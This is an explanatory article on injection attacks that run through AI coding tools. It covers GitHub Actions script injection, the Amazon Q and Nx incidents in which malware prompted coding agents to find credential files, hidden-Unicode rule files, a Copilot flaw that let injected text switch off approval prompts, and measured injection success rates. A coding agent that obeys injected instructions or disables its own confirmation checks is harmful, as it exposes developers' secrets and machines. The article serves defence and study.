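# Injection attacks through AI coding tools: how model output reaches shells, build pipelines and repositories

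## How text from a stranger becomes a command

An injection attack turns text that a program should only store, show or pass along into instructions that some program carries out. AI coding tools have opened a new route for these attacks. A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that read files, run commands and change code. Much of what it reads comes from strangers, including bug reports, proposed changes, comments and the documentation of other people's libraries. The model's output then goes to a shell that runs it, a build pipeline that acts on it, or a web page that displays it. Someone who can influence what the model reads can therefore sometimes reach the developer's machine, or the software the developer publishes, without breaking into either.

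Injection is much older than language models, and the mechanism is easier to see without one.

### Data treated as instructions

An interpreter, in the broad sense used here, is any program that acts on text as instructions. A shell reads a line of text and starts the program that the line names. A package installer follows a list of things to download and may run set-up scripts along the way. The engine that drives a build pipeline is also an interpreter, as is the part of a browser that turns a page's source into what appears on the screen. Each has a grammar that gives certain characters or words a special meaning, such as ending one command and starting another, and treats the rest as data. An injection succeeds when text from outside contains those characters or words and reaches a place where the interpreter acts on them.

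Suppose a project wants its log to show the title of every new bug report. A maintainer writes one line of shell script that prints "New report" followed by the title. Other software pastes each title into that line and passes the finished line to the shell. This works for a report titled "Login page is slow". Then a visitor files a report titled "Login page is slow; date". The semicolon ends a shell command, and "date" is a harmless program that prints today's date. The shell prints the title up to the semicolon, then runs the visitor's command and prints the date. The shell is working correctly, because nothing in the finished line distinguishes the maintainer's words from the visitor's.

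To fix this, the maintainer writes a fixed line with a placeholder for the title. The shell works out the line's structure (one command, one argument) before it inserts the title as that single argument, so the visitor still chooses the title but can no longer change the structure. The log shows the whole odd title, including the mark and the word "date", and nothing else happens. Programmers loosely call this quoting in shells, and use parameterised queries for the same purpose in databases.

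This repair is limited because the argument still goes to a program, and if that program is itself some kind of interpreter, the same problem arises there.

### What an outsider can set off on GitHub

Most of the documented cases take place on GitHub, a site where projects keep their code in repositories, which are folders of files with their full history. Open-source development depends on strangers opening issues and pull requests, which anyone with an account can do on a public repository. An issue is a bug report or request with a title, a body and a thread of comments. To open a pull request, a stranger makes a fork, which is a copy of the repository under their own control, changes the code there, and proposes that the maintainers merge the changes into the original.

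Projects also use continuous integration and continuous delivery (CI/CD) pipelines, which automatically test, build and publish software whenever a repository changes. GitHub's own system for this is GitHub Actions. Projects control it with workflows, which are files in the repository that specify which jobs to run, on which event and with which permissions. When the event occurs, GitHub starts a temporary machine, called a runner, and executes the job's steps on it. Many of those steps are shell scripts.

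The event that triggers a workflow can be an outsider's action, such as opening an issue or leaving a comment. Workflows often need details of that event, and GitHub provides expressions that stand for them. Owen (2026), in *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means*, explains that GitHub substitutes the value into the script before the shell runs it. A workflow author who puts the expression for an issue title straight into a shell step has therefore built the unsafe version of the bug-report log.

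Runners are worth attacking because of the credentials they hold. A secret is a credential, such as an API key or a publishing token, that the project makes available to a workflow. The repository token (GITHUB_TOKEN) is a temporary credential that the workflow uses to act on its own repository. Depending on its permissions, it may allow the workflow only to read files or also to change them. Jobs often receive credentials as environment variables, which are named values that programs in the job can look up, so an attacker who gets a single command to run may be able to copy them. If a stolen credential allows changes to the repository or publication of a package, the attacker can use it for a supply-chain attack, which reaches users through software or updates they already trust.

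GitHub offers two triggers for pull requests, and they give outsiders very different power. Under `pull_request`, GitHub uses the workflow file from the proposed change, so a stranger can rewrite the job itself. To limit the harm, GitHub by default gives jobs from forks a read-only token and withholds the project's secrets. This lets the project build and test the stranger's code while leaving little for a malicious build to steal.

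Some workflows, such as those that label pull requests or post a welcome message, need to write to the repository. They can use the `pull_request_target` trigger, which runs the workflow file from the original repository with access to the secrets and, where the permissions allow, a token that can write. This is reasonable as long as the workflow never runs the stranger's code. If it fetches the fork's files and then builds or tests them, the stranger's program runs on the same machine as the credentials. InfoQ (2026) describes such an attack, which security researchers call a "pwn request", on the awesome-go repository. Over 18 hours the attacker refined code that the workflow would run, obtained the repository token, and gained the ability to push commits and merge pull requests. Triggers for issues and comments also run jobs with the original repository's privileges, even though a stranger's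 text starts them.

Datadog Security Labs found that 38% of organisations had a GitHub Actions workflow vulnerable to script injection or to problems with dangerous triggers. According to an advisory that Openwall (2026) carried in March, one automated campaign was scanning for privileged triggers, workflows that execute code from forks, unvalidated input in shell steps, and workflows that start without checking who triggered them. *A free GitHub account was all it took*, a notice from the university security centre UT Austin RSOC, describes one misconfiguration that recurred across thousands of repositories, largely because developers copied workflow templates they did not fully understand, often with help from AI assistants that reproduced the same insecure patterns. Safer defaults can prevent some of these mistakes. The Hacker News reports one that refuses, in certain cases, to fetch the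 code of a pull request from a fork unless the workflow's author explicitly opts out.

### The campaign of 1 September 2026

A campaign that the security company Radware uncovered in autumn 2026 shows how much an attacker can do without involving a model. According to Owen, whose account draws on reporting by The Register, somebody posted 77 malicious issues, pull requests and comments to public GitHub repositories within 43 minutes on 1 September, and six more in the next two minutes. By 13 October Radware had confirmed a payload (the part of an attack that does harm when a program runs it or a model reads it) in 83 items across 61 repositories. The targets included the package collection Homebrew Cask, the browser Brave and GitHub's own documentation.

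Each post hid a shell command inside an HTML comment, which GitHub leaves out of the page it displays. A maintainer reading the issue in a browser would not have seen the command, but a workflow that received the raw text would have. If the command ran, it collected the job's environment variables and tried to send them to a server the attacker controlled. The posts came from 74 accounts, many with ordinary development histories, so Radware thinks the attacker had probably taken over those accounts. The researchers suspect that one person was behind the attack.

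Among the 61 repositories, Radware found evidence in workflow logs that the command had run in two cases. There may have been more, since this count includes only runs that left evidence. Even a low success rate may be worthwhile to an attacker, because the posts took very little effort to make. Radware could not establish whether the attacker gained write access, altered any source code or compromised downstream software. Gabi Nakibly of Radware suggested that the aim was to steal credentials, change the code and push it to others, but called this a guess. Radware told all the maintainers, and most of the repositories have since been closed or fixed.

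The whole campaign depended on targets carelessly pasting event text into shell code. If every target had passed that text as a separate argument, the commands would have remained in the logs as harmless strings. Radware's researchers found the posts while searching GitHub for attacks on AI models. Passing text as a separate argument does much less to stop those attacks.

### With a model in the chain

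In a variation on the earlier example, the project replaces its log line with a coding agent that reads each new report, tries to reproduce the bug and proposes a label. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that builds its prompt, checks its requests and runs its tools. It passes the report's title as a separate argument, so no shell parses it, but the title still appears in the model's prompt next to the project's own instructions.

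An attack through a coding tool takes two steps. First, the stranger's text has to steer the model. Text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's is called a prompt injection. It is an indirect prompt injection when the attacker places it in material the model reads while working, such as an issue, a file or a code comment. Researchers first demonstrated indirect prompt injection publicly in 2023. Second, the model's output has to reach an interpreter that runs it without adequate checks, as when the agent proposes a command and the harness passes it to the shell. The stranger's text can be ordinary English with no shell syntax, because the model writes the command. In 2026 an attacker used this kind of route, starting from an issue title, to produce an unauthorised release of the coding tool Cline.

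Besides issues, attackers can use instruction files such as CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md, which coding agents load as guidance from the project's owner. These are ordinary files in the repository, so anyone who can open a pull request can propose changes to them.

Quoting still helps where model output reaches the interpreter, provided that the command is fixed. If the harness has a prepared command for attaching a label and the model supplies only the label, the harness can pass the label as an argument and check it against a list of permitted labels. A hijacked model can then pick the wrong label but cannot start another program. Many coding agents, however, have access to a shell, where the model writes the entire command line, so there is no fixed structure for quoting to protect. Treating the whole line as data would mean never running it, which would defeat the purpose of the tool.

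Quoting a stranger's text does not protect a language model from instructions inside it. David C explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, by comparing models with databases queried in the language SQL. A database engine distinguishes instructions, which it carries out, from data, which it stores or uses in a query. Parameterised queries enforce that distinction, so the engine cannot interpret anything a visitor types as an instruction. A language model has no such separation. It receives the operator's instructions and the stranger's text as one sequence of tokens (the fragments into which it divides text) and predicts the next token.

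Developers can make injection harder by training the model to give priority to its instructions, marking passages that come from outside, or running a detector over incoming text. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not contain it, and is especially wary of blocking known bad phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. The objection is that these defences offer no guarantee, even if a model ignores injected instructions nearly every time. The NCSC says only that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection attacks can be". But an attacker on a public repository can try as often as they like, so a model that resists nearly every attempt may not be safe enough for a job that holds a publishing token.

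David C proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into using its powers on that party's behalf. Engineers can usually fix such a program, but if the confusion is inherent, they can only limit the damage and should assume that an attacker may gain direct use of every tool the model can call. The NCSC therefore gives most emphasis to safeguards outside the model that behave the same way every time. It also endorses a rule of thumb, from an exchange between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. This is demanding for the bug-report agent because anybody can open an issue. While the agent reads one, it should be able to do only what anybody can do, so something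 else has to have permission to change the code.

### Improper output handling

OWASP, a non-profit foundation whose lists of common software weaknesses many developers use as a checklist, includes the step from model to interpreter in its 2025 ranking of risks for applications built on language models. *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* defines the weakness as "insufficient validation, sanitization, and handling of the outputs generated by large language models" before other components receive them. Its first example is output that goes directly into a system shell. Others include generated database queries, scripts that run in a user's browser, and file paths that lead outside their intended folder.

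Prompt injection concerns a model's input, whereas improper output handling concerns what other software does with its output, and either can occur without the other. The NCSC gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. If the model approves the CV, the prompt injection has succeeded even though no interpreter has run the output. OWASP describes a chat feature that writes database queries. If a user asks for a query that deletes every table and nobody checks it, the tables are deleted without any prompt injection. A model can also invent the name of a software package, which may lead a developer to download malware that somebody has published under that name. The serious cases with coding agents mostly combine the two weaknesses, and OWASP lists exposure to indirect prompt injection among the conditions that make poor output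 handling more damaging.

Its main advice is to treat the model like any other user, and to validate its output and encode it for the destination before acting on it. This works well for output that should remain data, such as a review comment on a web page, but less well for a shell command, which is meant to be run. Coding tools therefore rely on two further controls. A command checker is harness code that decides whether a command proposed by the model may run. A sandbox uses the operating system to limit the files, processes and network that a program can reach. The checker is effective only if it classifies a command correctly from its text, while the sandbox limits what the command can do even if the checker is wrong.

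The number LLM05 comes from the 2025 list. OWASP (2026) released a new edition in August 2026, in which improper output handling dropped to tenth place and prompt injection stayed first, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection ranks first because of practitioners' judgement, and that recorded incidents alone would leave it out of the top ten. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to stop injection, so fewer clean cases reach public databases. This may well be right, but the count would also be low if the attacks were rarer than practitioners fear. OWASP's design advice, which is close to the NCSC's, is to assume that the model's instruction boundary will eventually fail, and to restrict what the model may do and what its output can reach.

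### The lethal trifecta and the Agents Rule of Two

Two short rules have become common ways of applying that advice. Willison published the first, the "lethal trifecta", in June 2025. An agent is open to data theft when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. A stranger's text can then direct the model to fetch the data and send it away. Removing any one of the three conditions prevents this kind of theft. A workflow that gives an agent secrets, an issue to read and an open network connection meets all three conditions. Cutting the network connection may not be enough, because a comment on a public issue can also carry data out.

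Meta published the Agents Rule of Two in October 2025, drawing on Willison's idea and a similar rule from the developers of the Chromium browser. Under Meta's rule, an agent should be able to do no more than two of these three things within one session: process untrustworthy input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change state or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent should not act autonomously, and a person or some other reliable check has to approve its actions.

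The important difference is that Meta's rule also covers agents that can "change state". Willison's trifecta describes how data leaks, so it doesn't cover an agent that can delete files or alter a build script but cannot send anything out. For coding agents, that kind of harm is at least as serious as a leak. The rule also includes guidance for tasks that need all three properties, whereas the trifecta only identifies a dangerous combination.

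Willison welcomed the rule but objected that Meta's diagram marked every pairing of two properties as safe. An agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do damage even without access to private data. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". Whether a coding agent needs supervision under the rule can depend on how a team classifies write access to a public repository. Because the code is public, the team could decide that its agent touches nothing sensitive and let it read issues and push commits unsupervised. If the team counts the repository as a sensitive system because other people install software built from it, the same agent has all three properties and needs someone to approve its changes.

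## Amazon Q and Nx, 2025: malicious prompts shipped inside developer tools

In two incidents in the summer of 2025, attackers hid a prompt inside a release of a developer tool and relied on AI tools on users' machines to turn it into commands. Each release contained malicious code meant to start the AI tool and give it the prompt, so the attackers didn't have to plant text in an issue and hope that a model would obey it. Both attackers got into an official release through a build pipeline that ran automatically on a stranger's pull request.

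### The Amazon Q extension

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS develops the assistant's extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code in a public GitHub repository. In July 2025 an outsider added code to that repository, and AWS shipped it to users in version 1.84.0 of the extension.

404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* first reported the attack and included the attacker's account of it. According to the extracts in Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection*, the attacker opened a pull request at the end of June from an account with no existing access and obtained administrator credentials. The attacker inserted the code on 13 July, and Amazon released it on 17 July.

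AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the breach to an "inappropriately scoped" GitHub token in the configuration of CodeBuild, AWS's service for building and testing software. In a companion bulletin, AWS (2025) describes how such a token can leak. CodeBuild automatically built a stranger's pull request, and the stranger's code could copy the repository credential from the machine's memory. The mistake was much the same as in the "pwn request" on awesome-go. Because the token allowed changes to the repository, the attacker could commit code directly, and the release process automatically included that commit.

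The planted prompt told an AI agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources, but it never reached a model. According to the public vulnerability record, reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), the injected code ran when the extension started, but a syntax error stopped it from calling the Q command-line tool. AWS concluded that the code had changed nothing in its services or in customers' environments. The attacker told 404 Media that the defect was deliberate, a warning to see whether Amazon would admit to poor security. That may be true, but an accidental error would have had the same effect. No check at AWS had stopped the code from reaching users of version 1.84.0, and they escaped harm because it was broken.

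AWS replaced the credentials, removed the code, released version 1.85.0 and withdrew 1.84.0. It also made CodeBuild's memory harder to read in builds that run without elevated privileges. AWS does not present this change as a full fix, because code in a build can still reach anything else in the build environment. It advises customers not to automatically build pull requests from untrusted contributors. One option it suggests is a filter that admits only trusted users.

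Such filters can fail too. In January 2026, AWS disclosed in *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) that the filters on four of its repositories were too loose and could have let an outsider gain administrative permissions. In *CodeBreach*, the cloud security company Wiz compares this weakness with the Amazon Q attack.

### How the attacker obtained Nx's publishing token

Nx is an open-source build tool with about six million installs a week, distributed through npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. On 21 August 2025, its developers merged a workflow that checked pull request titles. The workflow pasted each title straight into a shell script, almost exactly the same flaw as in the bug-report log.

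The workflow also used the privileged `pull_request_target` trigger. According to Strumpflohner in *S1ngularity*, Nx's post-mortem, the repository still had an old GitHub default that gave workflow tokens both read and write access. GitHub had changed that default in February 2023, but only for new repositories.

Somebody pointed out the flaw on X about six hours after the merge. The Nx team saw the post the next afternoon and removed the workflow from the main branch within half an hour, but this did not work. According to Nx's security advisory, which the vulnerability database OSV reproduces in *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025), the team had thought the danger limited because the title check used no secrets, and so overlooked what the repository token could do. They had also missed that `pull_request_target` takes the workflow file from the branch the pull request targets, and older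 branches still contained the flawed file. GitHub Security Lab (2025) identified two such branches.

On 24 August the attacker opened a pull request that the team believes targeted one of these outdated branches. Commands in its title used the repository token to start Nx's publishing workflow with altered code. That workflow had access to the npm publishing token, which the altered code sent to the attacker. Nx had protected its main branch against direct changes, but a workflow on any branch could use the publishing token. Strumpflohner calls this the project's one critical mistake, because it let anyone who got into the repository publish to npm.

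Reports soon appeared that an AI tool had written the flawed workflow. Houwing (2025), in *GitHub Actions learnings from the recent nx hack*, points to a "Generated with Claude Code" label on the change. Snyk's *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware in the Nx Malicious Package* (2025) says only that the contribution "is estimated" to have come from Claude Code. Nx confirms that its team merged the vulnerable workflow, but neither its advisory nor its post-mortem mentions AI authorship. The label is good evidence that somebody used Claude Code for the change, but it does not establish who or what wrote the vulnerable lines. Houwing puts as much weight on the review, noting that none of the people involved recognised the danger and that the project had no scanner checking its workflows, although GitHub offers one free to public repositories.

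### What the malicious Nx releases did

On the evening of 26 August the attacker used the stolen token to publish 19 malicious versions of eight packages in about two hours. Each version ran a set-up script when installed. Some victims had not knowingly installed Nx. The Nx Console extension for Visual Studio Code fetched the newest copy of the package to check its version number, so opening the editor was enough to run the script. The malicious versions lacked provenance, a signed record of where a package was built, so the team knew they had not come from its own pipeline. But npm also installs packages without provenance. It took about four hours to remove the malicious versions of the main package.

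Most of the script was ordinary malware. It collected environment variables and the user's GitHub and npm tokens, and posted them to a new public repository under the user's GitHub account. It also altered the files that run when a terminal opens, so that opening a new one would try to shut the computer down.

Unusually, the script looked for the command-line versions of the coding agents Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the agent with permission requests switched off and prompted it to list files that might hold credentials or other sensitive data. The agent had to work out which commands would find them. The malware then tried to upload the listed files.

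Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that more than 1,700 users had secrets made public. Almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens were still valid more than 24 hours after GitHub took the repositories down. In a second phase, the attacker used such tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz found at least 480 affected accounts and over 6,700 exposed repositories in this phase, with more than 700 belonging to one organisation. GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack* (2025) gives a higher figure of 10,767 repositories. Neither company explains the difference, though Wiz presents its figure as a minimum. Many of these repositories contained further credentials. In a third phase, the attacker used two compromised users' accounts to publish over 500 repositories belonging to a single organisation.

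Nx's main fix was to replace its stored publishing token with npm's Trusted Publisher system, which checks that a package comes from the project's own pipeline before accepting it. A person must also approve each release with a second authentication factor, and a team member must approve workflow runs that outside contributors trigger. Nx Console no longer installs the Nx package to check its version.

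### How often the AI step worked

The AI step worked for only a minority of victims. Wiz studied a sample of more than a thousand leaks and found at least one of the three tools on roughly half of the machines. Some of those tools lacked credit or valid credentials, or had other configuration problems. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Gemini refused less often, but almost a quarter of its runs failed because by default it can only work inside its current folder. In many other cases the agent searched only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

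Wiz estimates that the AI step succeeded in stealing data in under a quarter of cases. GitGuardian used a different measure and found a similar rate: the malware targeted an AI tool on 366 systems, and 95 of them produced the requested list. GitGuardian found such tools on only 33% of compromised systems, while Wiz found them on half, so the two companies probably studied slightly different sets of victims.

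The list of files was also of limited use to the attacker. Wiz found fewer than 100 distinct valid secrets in the 20,000 files that the malware uploaded, while the whole attack leaked over 2,000 verified secrets. Most of the leaked secrets therefore came through the conventional code.

The attacker apparently noticed the problem, because the prompt changed several times during the two hours of publishing. McCarty, a researcher at the security company Safety, replayed four versions on a test Mac and reports the results in *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack* (2025). One version worked every time with Gemini and never with Claude. Another worked every time with Claude and about half the time with Gemini. A third never worked with Gemini and worked in two of ten runs with Claude. McCarty infers that the attacker had not tested the later versions and was experimenting on real victims.

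McCarty's results come from a few runs on one machine, and they do not fully match the field evidence. Wiz associates refusals on victims' computers with the wording of one version, but Claude always carried out that version for McCarty. Both sets of results support the narrower conclusion that the attacker could not predict what a given tool would do on a given machine.

The AI step also made the attack easier to notice, at least at Amazon. AWS wrote in December 2025 that its security staff first learned of the Nx compromise from abnormal patterns in the prompts that AI software was running. They set up incident command within 30 minutes. AWS later added instructions for Amazon Q to reject credential-harvesting requests and hardened the tool's high-privilege modes.

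### What a prompt adds to malware

A prompt lets its author describe the target in words and leave the details to the agent. A conventional script can also search for credentials, with no subscription and no risk of refusal, but its author has to list the folders and file names to look for, and it does the same thing on every machine. In one of McCarty's tests, Gemini's first search command failed because it used options that macOS does not support. Gemini read the error, rewrote the command and completed the search. Someone writing that command by hand would have had to anticipate the difference between operating systems.

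Wiz sees the attack's novelty as a second advantage. Security software that looks for familiar malicious code may miss a paragraph of English, and the user chose to install the program that carries out the search. But each extra condition the attack depends on gives it another way to fail, and in the Nx case most of those failures occurred.

The agent gave the attacker no new privileges, because the set-up script already ran as the user and could open any file that the agent could. The same is broadly true of the Amazon Q extension, whose planted code could have tried to delete files without using a model. These cases differ from attacks in which a stranger can only write text and needs the agent to run commands, such as the one that led from an issue title to the unauthorised Cline release in 2026.

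Promptfoo's *When AI becomes the attacker* summarises a November 2025 report from Google's Threat Intelligence Group on two other malware families that query a language model while running. PROMPTFLUX had Gemini rewrite its code every hour, and PROMPTSTEAL used a Qwen model to write Windows commands during an attack. Both used a model to generate code, whereas the Nx script used the victim's complete coding agent, including its tools and paid account. The weak results from August 2025 may not hold for later malware, because the prompt was untested and any improvement in agents' ability to find files would also help intruders.

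### Whether this is prompt injection

Commentators, including Zenity Labs, often describe the Amazon Q incident as prompt injection. PromptRiskDB, which reproduces the case record from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, classes one step of the attack as direct prompt injection. The argument for the label is that an attacker wrote text meant to control a model against its user's interests, and that it matters little how the text reached the model.

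The vulnerability records, however, classify both cases as embedded malicious code. Amazon's record for the Q extension is reproduced in RedGem's *Inert Malicious script injected into Amazon Q Developer Visual Studio Code*, and the Nx record is in OSV. AWS's July bulletin on the extension does not mention prompt injection. The company did use the term that October, in *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), for flaws that an attacker could exploit when the assistant read a malicious file during a chat.

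The Nx prompt does not fit the earlier definition of prompt injection well, because it did not compete with any task from the user. It arrived through the channel the tool reserves for user requests, so an agent that carried it out was working as designed. "Malware with a prompt as a component" is a more accurate description. The Nx attack did depend on an older kind of injection, in the workflow that checked titles.

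The choice of label affects which defences look relevant. Training a model to distrust text from files and web pages would not have helped, because the prompt did not come from one the agent was reading. The model could only judge the request by its content, and a request to list configuration files is often innocent. GitGuardian fairly calls the refusals an "unintentional but valuable security control", although rewording can get around them. The limit on Gemini's working folder did not depend on recognising bad intent, and the share of Gemini runs it stopped was about the same as the share of Claude runs stopped by refusals. Neither could have protected the tokens that the script collected by itself, which would have been safe only if the malicious version had been kept out of the release or off the machine.

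## Code comments and instruction files that steer an assistant in the editor

An attacker who can only place text in a file, unlike those in the Amazon Q and Nx cases, needs the coding assistant to act on that text. This can start when a developer opens a project in an editor such as Cursor or Visual Studio Code (VS Code) and asks the assistant to fix a bug. The harness builds a prompt from the request, relevant project files, any instruction files and a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call, perhaps to read another file or run a command. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model has finished.

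A stranger may have written any of the files or results that enter this loop. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* explains that VS Code labels which text comes from the system, the user and the tools, but the service behind it combines it all into a single text prompt. If the model then follows the stranger's instructions, the outcome depends on whether the harness runs the next tool call immediately or requires the developer's approval first.

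### Early demonstrations with code completion

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and tried it on several applications, including GitHub Copilot, which at that time suggested lines of code for the developer to accept. They put an instruction in a comment inside a software package. When a developer opened the package, Copilot could include the comment in the model's context, and the instruction influenced its suggestions until Copilot dropped the comment.

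The attack worked, but Greshake and colleagues called it "very sensitive to context", and it became much less effective inside larger applications. They could not tell how feasible it was in practice because Copilot's rules for choosing context were secret. They also noted that an attacker whose package a developer imports can already run code on that developer's machine. The comment's main advantage over malicious code was that it was harder to detect, since automated tests ignore comments and only a person reading the code would find it.

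*ShadowCode* (2024) identified only two earlier demos of such attacks against code models. Both were simple, had no malicious function and relied on large amounts of readable comments, and the paper concluded that they posed no realistic threat. This was a fair judgement for a completion tool, because a developer still had to accept the suggestion and run it. By 2025, however, assistants could edit files and run commands themselves, and many projects contained files written to instruct them.

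### Rule files with invisible text

Cursor's instruction files, called rule files, set out coding standards and describe a project's structure. Developers often copy them from public collections. In March 2025 the security company Pillar Security described an attack it named the "Rules File Backdoor". According to Karliner (2025), in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*, the researchers added instructions to a rule file in Unicode characters that do not appear on screen. A reviewer saw only ordinary advice about web pages, but the model also received the invisible text. When the researchers asked Cursor for a simple web page, it wrote one that loaded a script from an attacker-controlled site, and its reply did not mention the script. Pillar demonstrated the same attack on Copilot.

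The assistant ran no harmful command in this demonstration, but harm would follow if someone published the page and visitors' browsers ran the script. A poisoned rule file also keeps working after the first session. It affects everyone who uses the assistant on that project and often survives in forks.

Cursor told Pillar that the risk was the users' responsibility, and kept to this position after receiving more detail. GitHub replied that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions. This is partly fair, since developers choose which rule files to import and which code to keep. But GitHub's own pull request page did not display the invisible characters either, so reviewers could not see them there. On 1 May 2025 GitHub began to show a warning on files that contain hidden Unicode text. The warning helps with hidden text, but not with a visible harmful instruction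 in a long file that nobody reads closely.

Attackers have since used shared instruction files in real attacks. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a scan by the security company Snyk of 3,984 agent skills, which are shareable packages of instructions for coding agents. Snyk found critical security issues in 13.4% of them, and 91% of the skills it confirmed as malicious combined prompt injection with conventional malware. In build pipelines, an instruction file may take effect even from an unmerged pull request, a route that the GitInject experiments tested.

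### The Copilot flaw CVE-2025-53773

By mid-2025 Copilot's agent mode in VS Code could run commands, but it was supposed to ask the developer before taking sensitive actions. GitHub describes this confirmation as the primary defence against prompt injection and the model's own mistakes, but says that asking about every action would be tedious. The harness therefore carried out some kinds of action without asking, including editing files in the project. The editor showed the developer each edit with a choice to keep or undo it, but had already saved the edit to disk.

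The assistant could edit the project's editor settings file, including an experimental setting that turned off every confirmation. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, showed that an injected instruction could make the assistant change this setting and then run commands on the developer's machine without asking. Rehberger reported the flaw to Microsoft on 29 June 2025, and at least one other researcher, Markus Vervier of Persistent Security, reported it separately. Microsoft fixed it in August. MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* classes the flaw as command injection and rates its severity 7.8 out of 10. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025) lists Visual Studio 2022 as affected from version 17.14.0 until the fix in 17.14.12. The 2026 article by Liu and colleagues describes the same weakness under a different number, CVE-2025-62222.

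GitHub's own security assessment found related problems. In one test, the assistant edited a configuration file that VS Code reloaded immediately, and a program started before the tester could review the change. In two others, the assistant sent a GitHub token to an outside website without asking. One leak was possible because VS Code's check for trusted web addresses was faulty, and the other because a browser tool meant for testing local sites also opened external ones.

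Whether the harness required the user's confirmation had depended mostly on the kind of action. Editing a file is usually harmless, but some files control what the editor runs or whether it requires confirmation. VS Code now requires confirmation before the assistant opens a new web address, and no longer lets it edit files outside the project. When GitHub published its account in August 2025, a preview version also required confirmation before edits to sensitive files, such as configuration files.

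Rehberger would go further and have a person approve each edit before the editor saves it, as many other editors allow. GitHub chose to save edits immediately so that the agent can work through several files step by step. Its narrower fix interrupts the developer less, but it works only if the list of sensitive files is complete. A complete list is hard to make because, as Rehberger points out, developers often use several agents in one project, and one agent may be able to rewrite the configuration of another.

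### The AIShellJack experiments

*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a poisoned rule file leads an assistant to run an attacker's commands. Its automated test system, AIShellJack, has 314 payloads covering 70 techniques from ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of how intruders attack systems. The researchers adapted the payloads from an open-source collection of security tests. Most described an action in neutral language and left the assistant to write the command.

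The researchers took five rule files from a popular public collection and paired each with an open-source project in a suitable language. In each run, the system put one payload in the rule file, opened the project in the editor and asked the assistant to refactor the code (reorganise it without changing what it does) according to the rules. It then recorded every command the assistant ran, allowing up to three minutes for a response.

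The study used Cursor 1.2.2 and GitHub Copilot in VS Code 1.102. Cursor's Auto mode, which chooses a model by itself, ran on all five projects, and the attack succeeded in between 66.9% and 84.1% of runs, depending on the project. The researchers compared editors and models on one TypeScript project, with these success rates:

| Model | Cursor | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 83.4% | not tested |
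| Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 41.1% |

The study's breakdown of outcomes gives 73.9% for Cursor with Gemini, not 76.8%. By either figure, Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the injected instruction far more often in Cursor than in Copilot, so resistance must depend on the harness and its prompts as well as on the model. In 44.9% of the runs with Copilot and Gemini, the assistant ran ordinary development commands but none that matched the payload. Liu and colleagues could not establish why, because they recorded commands and code changes but not the assistants' reasoning.

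#### What counted as success

The system compared the commands the assistant ran with the one the payload called for. It counted a success if at least a fifth of the expected command's parts matched, or if any matching part went beyond routine preparation such as creating a folder, so an attack could count as successful without finishing. Two of the researchers checked 339 of the 2,826 runs by hand. They agreed with the automatic verdict in 99.1% of cases and found that 89.6% of the successful attacks had carried out the whole action. If that share applies throughout, the highest success rate falls from 84% to about 75% when only completed attacks count.

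The overall rates also combine actions of very different severity. In Cursor's Auto mode, payloads that only gathered information about the system succeeded 91.1% of the time. The rate was 68.2% for payloads aimed at credentials and 55.6% for those that sent data out, although the last group had only nine.

A smaller test with 20 payloads varied the wording. Changing the developer's request made little difference, with 15 to 19 attacks succeeding even when the request concerned a different task and did not mention the rule file. But changing how the injected text presented its instruction reduced the number of successes from 19 to zero. The main results therefore describe one effective way of presenting an instruction, so a careless attacker would do worse, and one who tailored the text to a particular assistant might do better.

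The researchers had also set both editors to run every command without approval. They defend this as common practice among developers and as necessary for testing at this scale. The figures therefore show how often the model followed the injected instructions when nobody could stop it.

To test whether blocking direct use of the terminal would be enough, they changed the payloads so that the assistant would put the harmful action into the project's source code instead. It did so in 277 of 314 cases (88.2%). A developer who later ran the program would also run that code, without seeing a prompt about a terminal command. This is a gap in approval prompts, but no developer took part in the test, so it cannot show how often someone would notice the strange code before running it.

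#### How far the results apply to current products

The latest version of the study still covers the same two editor releases from 2025, and Anthropic and Google have since released several generations of newer models. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the rates may change with updates. The 84% figure was measured on Cursor in 2025 and is not an estimate of how likely an attack on a current assistant is to work.

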